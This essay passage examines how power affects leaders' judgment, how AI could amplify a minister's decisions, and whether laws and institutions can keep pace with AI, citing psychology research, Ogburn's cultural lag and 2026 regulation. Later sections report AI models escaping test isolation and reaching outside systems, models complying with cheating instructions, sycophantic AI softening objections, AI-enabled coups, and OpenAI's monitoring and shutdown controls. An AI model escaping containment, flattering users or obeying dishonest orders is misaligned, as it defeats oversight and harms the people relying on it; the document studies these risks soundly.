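A minister whose AI lets her run ten times as many projects has more power than before, and that power may change how well she judges. If it makes her judgment worse, the gap between her capability and her judgment widens further. Under the break-even rule, if AI increases the number and size of her projects enough to multiply yearly harm by 30, and power makes her a tenth more likely to get each project badly wrong, yearly harm rises 33-fold instead. A small effect on her error rate would therefore add little to the harm from amplification. Power would matter much more if it made her judgment far worse or removed the people who catch her mistakes.

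The leading theory comes from Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's *Power, Approach and Inhibition* (2003). Powerful people control things that others need, so they meet more rewards and fewer threats. According to the theory, this strengthens *approach*, the pursuit of rewards, and weakens *inhibition*, the tendency to stop and check for danger. If so, powerful people should be in better moods, notice opportunities, make snap judgments and act on impulse, while people without power should be anxious and watchful.

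The theory does not predict that power makes anyone's aims worse. Tyler Sabey, a management researcher who led a large review of the evidence, compares power to caffeine, saying that it strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has. The W. P. Carey School of Business's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) reports that the review linked power to helping others and speaking up as well as to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment.

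### Advice that powerful people ignore

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports the experiments most relevant to the minister. In one, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. Everyone then saw the right answers, presented as another person's estimates, and could revise their own guesses. People who had recalled having power moved 19 per cent of the way towards the advice, those who had recalled lacking it moved 28 per cent, and those who had described their meals moved 26 per cent. The people who had recalled having power were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no better than anyone else's.

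Another experiment used real advice of uneven quality. After the same kind of writing exercise, 126 students estimated the tuition fees of seven universities and saw an earlier student's estimates. The high-power group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, and the low-power group's by $8,748. If power made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that power reduced accuracy. There is stronger evidence that the high-power group used the advice badly. Their errors were $1,542 larger than if they had averaged their own guesses with the advice, compared with $498 larger for the low-power group.

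A formula shows how much such stubbornness costs. Suppose the minister gives advice a weight $w$ and her own estimate the rest. If her errors and the adviser's are independent, and the adviser's typical error is $k$ times hers, her typical error after advice, as a share of what it was before, is

$$\sqrt{(1-w)^2 + k^2w^2}.$$

| Weight on advice | Adviser as accurate as she is ($k = 1$) | Adviser with half her typical error ($k = 0.5$) |
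|---|---|---|
| 19% (high-power students) | 83% | 82% |
| 25% (low-power students) | 79% | 76% |
| Best possible weight | 71% | 45% |

Power worsens her judgment by a few percentage points in either case. Most of the loss comes from a reluctance to take advice, which the low-power group also showed, and the loss grows when the adviser is better than she is. A minister who listened this little would therefore miss most of the benefit of a very accurate AI adviser. But people in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed AI advisers more readily than human ones, and See and colleagues used only human advice, so she may listen to her AI more than to her officials.

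See and colleagues also asked 208 incoming business students to rate their own power at work, and asked the students' coworkers how open the students were to advice. The correlation between power and openness was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. It became statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the coworkers had known the student, and whether they thought the student was a good leader.

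*Power and overconfident decision making* (2012), by Nathanael Fast and colleagues, reports five experiments on whether overconfidence of this kind costs people money. The experiments used the recall exercise, a measure of people's power at work, and assignment to high-power or low-power roles. People with power made overconfident decisions and lost money as a result. The effect disappeared when they were not thinking about their power, or when the researchers led them to feel incompetent in their role. In an earlier experiment by Fast's group, which Stanford Graduate School of Business (2008) describes, people could roll a die themselves or have someone else roll it. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll it, compared with 58 per cent of the low-power group, though the choice could not affect the odds.

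### What survives replication

Much of this research relies on making volunteers feel powerful for a few minutes, a method with a poor record. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had recalled having power were worse at seeing things from another person's side. When asked to draw a capital E on their foreheads, 33 per cent of them drew it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12 per cent of people who had recalled lacking power.

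In another of Galinsky's experiments, 42 students read about a colleague who had eaten badly at a restaurant and emailed the friend who had recommended it that the place was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew that the colleague was being sarcastic, but the friend did not. Students who had recalled having power were more likely to assume that the friend would see the sarcasm, a large difference of 0.77 standard deviations. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test with 2,969 people and found a difference of only 0.03, which is practically nothing. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, the replication project FORRT lists this as the only attempt to repeat the 2006 work.

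Sometimes the method does not even make people feel more powerful. *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* describes three preregistered studies, meaning that the researchers published their plans beforehand, and standard techniques failed in the first two. The recall exercise is a form of social priming, which tries to shift behaviour by bringing an idea to mind. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* counted 70 close replications, of which 12 reproduced the original effect. All 12 had one of the original researchers on the team. The recall exercise may be more reliable than that record suggests, because writing about one's own experience of power is a stronger prompt than most priming studies use.

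A stronger prompt does not guarantee a strong effect, however. Körner, Schütz and Petersen, in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (2024), asked some people to imagine choosing a flatmate and others to imagine applying for a room they badly needed. The first group felt much more powerful. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood practical procedures such as tying a tie, and wrote explanations for trained judges to rate. The high-power group rated themselves about half a point higher than the judges did, while the low-power group's ratings almost matched the judges'. This supports Fast's result, though the researchers had not planned the comparison. In a second study, of 202 people, power had no effect on how much people overrated their understanding of zips and toilets.

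Pooled research is more favourable to the theory. Sabey's review, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), combined 813 samples with 269,534 participants and found the theory well supported. Power increased approach more than it reduced inhibition, and it affected behaviour mostly through people's feelings and less through their thinking. A review this large gives a good estimate of reported effects, but its average can still be too high if journals prefer positive results. For example, according to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), "power poses", such as standing tall with arms spread, made people feel somewhat more powerful, but their effect on behaviour almost disappeared once reviewers allowed for unpublished failures.

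Two Chinese reviews suggest that feeling powerful and holding power can have different effects. *权力接近−抑制行为理论* (卫 and 焦, 2025) pooled 154 articles and found that holding real power made people feel powerful, which made them less inhibited, but that it also directly made them more inhibited. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined results from 14,871 people and found that a temporary feeling of power made no significant difference to how much they helped others.

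The best-supported finding is that people who feel powerful are in better moods and act more boldly. They are probably also more confident in their own judgment. The loss of accuracy is small and uncertain, and the best test of whether power stops people from seeing another's point of view found no effect.

### People who hold real power

Experiments that make people feel powerful for a few minutes are a poor guide to the effects of ten years in office. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan, John Antonakis and colleagues came closer by giving volunteers control over real money. Leaders decided how much they and their followers would earn, and could choose to pay themselves more in ways that shrank the group's total. Leaders with more followers or more options to choose from did this more often. Those who scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them over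 time. The result concerns values more than judgment, and it is evidence against the hope that a decent minister will stay decent however much her powers grow.

The best-known field evidence comes from the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2008). Companies often pay their chief executives partly in options, which give the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Executives' salaries and reputations already depend on the company, so cautious ones usually cash in valuable options early. Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they kept valuable options until the final year before expiry. In 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994, the odds of buying another company were 65 per cent higher under an overconfident chief executive. When these executives announced a purchase, their company's share price fell by 0.9 per cent on average,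 compared with 0.12 per cent for the others.

Overconfidence is not always a fault in an executive. David Hirshleifer and colleagues reported in 2012 that overconfident chief executives in innovative industries won more patents for the money they spent on research. But the study does not show that running a company made anyone overconfident. Malmendier and Tate's 2009 work is more informative about that. They compared executives who had won awards from the business press with similar executives who had not. After the awards, the winners' companies did worse, while the winners earned more and spent more time on outside boards and writing books. The decline was greatest in companies with weak board supervision.

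David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that high office can cause a disorder they called *hubris syndrome*. They listed fourteen symptoms, including contempt for advice and a belief that one answers only to history or God. A diagnosis required at least three symptoms, including at least one of five that did not overlap with known personality disorders. Owen and Davidson expected the syndrome to follow years of success with few constraints and to fade after the leader lost power. Their cases, drawn from a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, included David Lloyd George, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

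Owen and Davidson's account fits the gap argument so neatly that it calls for caution. They worked from public records and biographies, and they knew how each leader's story had ended. Owen had also led a party that opposed Thatcher. Few people would call a leader's confidence hubris if the war or the reform had succeeded, so the diagnosis partly depends on whether the leader failed. The syndrome is best treated as a testable hypothesis. Researchers could ask judges who do not know the outcomes to rate leaders' private papers from their first and last years in office.

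### Did power change them, or did it attract them?

Overconfident leaders may have been overconfident before they gained power. Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues (2025), in *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence*, confirmed an earlier finding that the more people want status, the more they tend to overrate themselves. Ithurburn, Moore and Pedersen (2025), in *Power Motivations and Risk Preferences*, found that people with a strong desire to dominate others take more risks.

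Promotion can also favour risk-takers. Suppose a ministry has 80 careful managers and 20 gamblers, and promotes everyone who has a spectacular success. If a careful manager has a 5 per cent chance of one and a gambler a 30 per cent chance, the ministry will on average promote four careful managers and six gamblers. Most of its new leaders will then be gamblers, and each will have a success they can cite as evidence of skill.

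Better selection would help if power mainly attracts overconfident people, and term limits would help if it mainly makes people overconfident. If power creates overconfidence, every increase in a leader's power, including any from AI, makes it worse. If power only attracts overconfident people, AI leaves their judgment unchanged but lets them apply it to more decisions. Sabey's comparison of power with caffeine combines the two explanations, and the evidence so far fits that view about as well as either explanation alone.

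### When power makes people careful

See and colleagues acknowledge contrary evidence from studies in which powerful people were better at concentrating on information that served their goals and were less swayed by irrelevant examples. A minister with that kind of focus might pay more attention to a groundwater report if protecting the wells were one of her goals. But many of these studies induce a feeling of power in the same way as the studies that found power harms judgment, so the replication failures weaken them too.

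Leaders' judgment seems to depend partly on what they think power is for. Frank de Wit and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who saw power as a responsibility took more advice than those who saw it as an opportunity. Having to answer to others can also help. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully and self-critically if they know, before making up their minds, that they will have to explain their reasoning to an audience whose views they don't know. A minister who knows before choosing a route that she will face a hard interview is likely to examine the wells. People who are asked to explain themselves only after committing to a decision mostly look for ways to defend it, as she might at an inquiry ten years later.

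In See and colleagues' survey, people whose colleagues rated them as open to advice were much more likely to be rated as good leaders. This may partly reflect how much the raters liked them, but it suggests that leaders who ignore advice to look strong often misjudge how others see them.

### A staff that is partly AI

Officials can limit a leader by telling her that she is wrong or by refusing to carry out an order. On 20 October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned instead. The third official in line carried out the order, but the country learned from the resignations what was happening. Nixon soon had to hand over tape recordings and accept a new prosecutor.

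Suppose an order needs the work of twenty officials, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. If copies of an AI model that never refuses replace fifteen of them, the chance falls to $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23 per cent. Copies of a model tend to act alike, so the chance of a refusal depends heavily on how developers designed the model. If they built it to refuse orders of this kind nine times in ten, and every copy made the same choice, the chance would rise to 92 per cent.

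The danger in this is partly conjecture, since no government yet runs mainly on AI staff. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that leaders have always needed many people's cooperation to seize power, and that an AI workforce loyal to one person would remove that need. Amodei similarly argues in his January 2026 essay that dictatorships need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to what people will do.

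Research by Köbis and colleagues on delegated dishonesty provides some experimental evidence about refusals. Both people and AI models acted as agents receiving instructions. When told to cheat outright, most of the human agents did not fully comply, but the models mostly did. Explicit prohibitions made the models more honest, though not reliably so. The models date from before 2026 and the stakes were a few coins, so the result is only a hint about what a minister's system would do. But it shows that compliance can rise when machines replace people, even if nobody intends it.

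AI's effect on dissent is harder to predict. Officials keep quiet because they want to be promoted, and Japan's leaders in 1941 also had to fear assassins. An AI system has no career to protect and can tell the minister at any hour that her canal will ruin the wells. It can also read every report that her officials were too busy or too nervous to pass on. But tests have found AI models to be sycophantic, so a system may soften its objections to suit her. She can also change its instructions or switch to a more agreeable system without dismissing any experts, and without anyone resigning or talking to a newspaper.

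Nobody knows whether commanding AI systems makes people feel powerful as commanding people does. If it does, the experiments on confidence and advice suggest it would make users somewhat bolder. Bendahan and Antonakis's result about larger followings may not carry over, because the leaders in their study profited at their followers' expense and AI systems earn no wages.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, raised a more general worry in two December 2018 posts, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*. He argued that AI designers should not assume that human users are safe. Machine-learning systems often fail in conditions unlike those they trained on, and Dai suspected that human values have the same weakness. An AI that faithfully served its users could give them power faster than their moral development could keep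 up, or put them in situations where their value judgments would be almost random. It could also persuade them with wrong but very convincing moral arguments while trying to help.

Dai argues by analogy, and the laboratory evidence on power is too weak to confirm the argument. But it identifies a case that the research barely covers, that of someone who gains great power quickly. Even presidents rise over decades and face opposition throughout. Someone who acquired a large number of capable AI workers in a year would have had no such preparation.

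Lerner and Tetlock's conditions suggest one protection. An AI reviewer could question the minister's plan before she commits to it, and send its objections to her and to an auditor or parliamentary committee at the same time. She could still overrule it, but she could not quietly change its instructions, and she would have to explain her reasons to people whose reaction she could not predict. A careful minister might set this up herself, but an overconfident one would see no need for it, so someone else would have to require it before she had the power to refuse.

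## Whether institutions can adapt at the speed of AI

A parliament could require the water minister to submit her canal to an independent reviewer, but only if it passed the law before she finished building. Suppose a court needs four years to decide whether the forty villages have a right to their groundwater. If the canal takes fifteen years, the court rules before most of it is built. If AI cuts the work to three years, the court rules after the canal has been running for a year, when it can do much less for the villages.

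### Half a century of industrial accidents

The American sociologist William Ogburn called this pattern *cultural lag* in *Social Change* (1922). He argued that a society's material things, such as machines and factories, usually change before the customs, laws and institutions that people use to adjust to them. Until those catch up, people live under rules that suited earlier conditions.

His main example is compensation for injured workers in the United States. When most people farmed or used hand tools, accidents were rare, and courts dealt with them by looking for the person at fault. Factories and railways made injuries common. In the same decades, courts accepted three defences from employers that defeated most claims: that the worker had taken on the ordinary risks of the job, that he had been careless himself, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident.

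Ogburn measured the lag by dating its start and end. The end was fairly easy to date, because state laws that paid injured workers without proof of fault spread quickly after 1910, and nearly all the highly industrial states had one by the end of 1915. He had no accident records for the start, so he had to estimate it. About 3.5 million men worked in industry, transport and trade in 1870. At the 1913 rate of roughly one death per thousand workers a year, about 3,500 of them would have died on the job in 1870. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, so the lag was about half a century. On the same assumptions, some 300,000 men died in these jobs between 1870 and 1910.

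Legislators did act during those years. Alabama weakened the fellow-worker defence in 1885, and other states later passed similar reforms, but these did little good. In New York, after one such reform, insurers still paid out on only one reported injury in eight. The compensation laws went further and made employers pay regardless of who was at fault. In a group of iron and steel plants that Ogburn cites, accidents became about half as frequent between 1912 and 1917, though he did not credit the laws with the whole decline. The incentives view predicts a decline, since the laws made the people who could prevent accidents bear more of the harm.

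Germany's 1884 compensation system gave Americans a model, but they took much longer to adopt their own. They were slow partly because most state legislatures met only every two years and courts struck down early laws in Maryland, Montana and New York. Ogburn also blamed divided interests, because workers needed the change but the whole society had to make it. He thought it would have come sooner if everyone had been at risk of injury.

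### When a lag begins

Critics object that Ogburn treats technology as the cause of social change and society as passive. LibreTexts' *Ogburns Theory* distinguishes hard determinism, in which technology governs social life, from soft determinism, in which technology exerts pressure but people can still choose the outcome. Ogburn was closer to soft determinism, since he wrote that people could in principle adjust before a material change arrived, though this would take a great deal of planning and prediction. But his own example gives the critics a stronger argument, which he missed. The courts created the three defences while factories were spreading, and owners who seldom paid for accidents had little reason to prevent them, so the law was partly responsible for how dangerous the factories became.

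It is also hard to measure a lag without assuming what people should have done and when. The lag before 1915 is 74 years if it starts with the first American case to accept the fellow-worker defence, in 1841, but 31 years if it starts when Germany showed that compensation could work. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the idea of cultural lag survived sound criticism because it let social scientists appear impartial while they took sides. Ogburn saw part of the problem and warned that not every proposed reform is an improvement, so a society that rejects one is not necessarily late.

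The lag between a technology and the law is even harder to measure for AI, because people disagree about whether AI needs special laws at all. Someone who thinks ordinary law is enough will see a new AI statute as mistaken and premature. A lag in years is still worth calculating, as long as whoever calculates it specifies which events mark its start and end.

### The case for having time to adapt

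Ogburn's lag does less damage if the technology spreads slowly, and Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI will. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Narayanan gives an example in his World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are a method, an AI code editor is a product, people who make simple apps with it are early adopters, and highly personalised software would come only after a longer period of adaptation.

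A model that can plan a canal might exist in January, but a water ministry needs software that works with its own land register and river gauges. Officials then have to learn to trust it, and the ministry has to reorganise before it can approve a route in days. These steps take years, and auditors and judges can use that time to catch up.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so institutions have many chances to shape the results and can worry less about how fast laboratories improve their models. They also corrected the misreading that "normal" means predictable. Some harms of AI companions and sycophancy surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many expected had not appeared. Like Wildavsky, they put resilience ahead of prediction.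 Resilience requires institutions to react quickly, and Ogburn's half-century is a discouraging precedent for that.

Their critics doubt that the past is a guide. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people do, including managing other AI systems. If it can, the slow steps in adoption would speed up, because most are slow only when people do them. A ministry that takes years to retrain its officials might then be overtaken by one that hires almost none.

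Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework but changed its emphasis. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called it correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as AI that improves itself, and said people should take that possibility seriously. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and wrote that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change". They still expect people and organisations to set the pace. The 2025 essay had argued that keeping AI under human control required no drastic policy interventions. The two positions are compatible, but the later one would require governments to do far more.

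### How fast people have taken up AI

The evidence up to December 2026 supports both sides, depending on who is counted. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and less than four years later its products had more than a billion weekly users. The internet took until about 2005 to reach a billion users, more than a decade after the first popular web browser. AI had an easier start because its users already owned phones and computers.

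Organisations have moved more slowly. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent daily. In the survey behind McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, calls the adoption of these tools so normal that it is boring.

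These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy as a whole. They are less reassuring about accidents, because slow adoption reduces the danger only in proportion to the number of institutions that hold back. If 1,000 ministries would each start one project without AI, and a quarter of them adopt AI and start ten instead, the total rises from 1,000 projects to 3,250, even though three-quarters of the ministries have changed nothing. A single early adopter could also do serious harm while average adoption stayed low.

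### What legislators did in the same years

States passed the first US laws aimed at the most advanced AI. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required outside audits from 2026. A less strict law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That fine is less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

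Illinois went further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026 and which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The federal government has shown less interest. In September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

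The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release, which is close to the advance planning that Ogburn thought possible but rare. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the first of these duties would have begun on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready. Europe still lagged despite planning ahead, because writing the detailed rules took longer than passing the law.

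The table compares three lags. The first uses Ogburn's dates, the second runs from the scientific warning to the treaty, and the third starts with the release of ChatGPT.

| Problem | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial accidents in the United States | 1850–1870 | Compensation laws in most industrial states, about 1915 | 45–65 years |
| CFCs and the ozone layer | Molina and Rowland's warning, 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years |
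| Advanced AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | About 3 years |
| Advanced AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | First audits under SB 315, 2028 | At least 5 years |

Governments have responded to AI much sooner than American states responded to factory accidents, which is evidence against the idea that institutions always take generations to adapt. But the starting dates are not comparable. Counting from the invention of CFCs in 1928, for example, would make that lag 59 years, about as long as the one for industrial accidents. The end date for AI is also doubtful, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to write down and publish what they do. A later historian might compare it with Alabama's reform of 1885 rather than with the compensation laws that finally worked.

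A lot can also happen during a short delay if the technology changes quickly. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of it. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Mathematics is a favourable test for AI because computers can check the answers, and a benchmark score does not measure danger. But over the same fourteen months California's law came into force, New York and Illinois enacted laws that had not yet taken effect, and the European Union postponed its main duties by an even longer period.

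### Faster rules inside one company

Ogburn expected organisations close to a new technology to adapt sooner than governments, and OpenAI's record in 2026 is consistent with this. In July one of its models broke out of an isolated environment during an internal test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not deployed the model to customers, so the incident counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise at deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models improve.

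That document, of 18 August, announced that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company now required stronger isolation for risky work and automated monitoring whenever its stronger models used tools in training or evaluation. If the monitors reported a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that the company was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

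OpenAI's first repairs lasted about a month. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company stopped again because its upgrades had proved insufficient. On 20 September, an AI agent in training reached the internet through a gap in its isolation, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. According to Condon, the company promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

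More rules followed within weeks. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal is based on the *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power already use, though OpenAI admits that it cannot yet match their rigour. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described placing outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, inside the company. Two days later OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for the whole life of a model.

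*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, summarises OpenAI's safety rules for models in development. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not think a model's own good behaviour is dependable enough yet. Frontier training runs without an internet connection, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

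OpenAI went from a breach to a fairly full set of rules in about four months, while the first audits in Illinois will come about eighteen months or more after the state's governor signed the law. A company can move this fast because the people who see the problem can also change the rules, without a vote or an appeal. They can reverse the rules just as easily, and the rules don't bind anyone else. Axios reports that Anthropic saw no need for a similar pause because, it said, its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that would require one. OpenAI was also learning from failures that did limited damage, and Wildavsky's resilience suits failures of that kind.

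Public law changes slowly and companies' own rules can change quickly, but the two can support each other. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices meet California's law and the European code for general-purpose AI. When the law requires a company to publish such commitments, officials can later ask whether it kept them.

### Whether AI can speed up the rules

AI has most clearly helped with enforcement. OpenAI's monitoring uses detectors to inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which no human staff could do at that volume. In the September breach, according to 日本時事新聞, the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but people took another two and a half hours to stop the work. That is five times the half-hour that the August rules allowed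 for the most serious alerts.

OpenAI responded by taking people out of that decision. Under the November rules, a job stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. When a person orders a stop to research work, a central system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. An automatic stop suits this rule because it is easy to tell whether an isolated model has reached the internet. An inspector could similarly enforce a limit on the canal's flow with a gauge and a gate. But whether the canal harms the villages unreasonably is a question for a court, and a machine's fast answer would not settle it for people who reject the machine's authority.

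Audits are a harder case. An AI auditor could read every log a company keeps, while a human team reads a sample. But a good audit also needs new tests for dangers the company has not considered, and METR's trial suggests that models are still poor at designing them. An AI auditor would also have to be independent of the company's own model. The evaluators that OpenAI admitted in November are outside organisations with their own staff, and the company's protocols for them cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

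Lawmaking has the least to gain from AI, if Ogburn was right about the causes of delay. An AI system could draft a groundwater bill in an afternoon and compare it with the laws of fifty countries, but American legislators already had a German model to copy and still took about thirty years. AI will not make a parliament sit more often or reconcile the capital with the villages. Opponents can use it too. If it helps the villages file a complaint in a day, it also helps the ministry file a thousand pages in reply, and the judge has to read both. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a "post-human bureaucracy". AI might speed up technical work, such as writing the standards that held up Europe's high-risk duties, where the delay came from the amount of detail.

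Legislators can also limit a project until the institution has ruled on it. A parliament could decide now that no large canal may run at more than a tenth of its full flow until a court has heard the people downstream. The court could still take four years, but the villages would keep most of their water in the meantime. OpenAI's proposal for safety documentation works this way inside a company, and Altman and Brockman's proposed limits on capability would extend it to the whole industry. The drawback is that anyone who can prolong the hearing can block the canal, including people whose wells are not at risk. So the parliament would need to set a deadline for objections, and a judge would have to be willing to enforce it.
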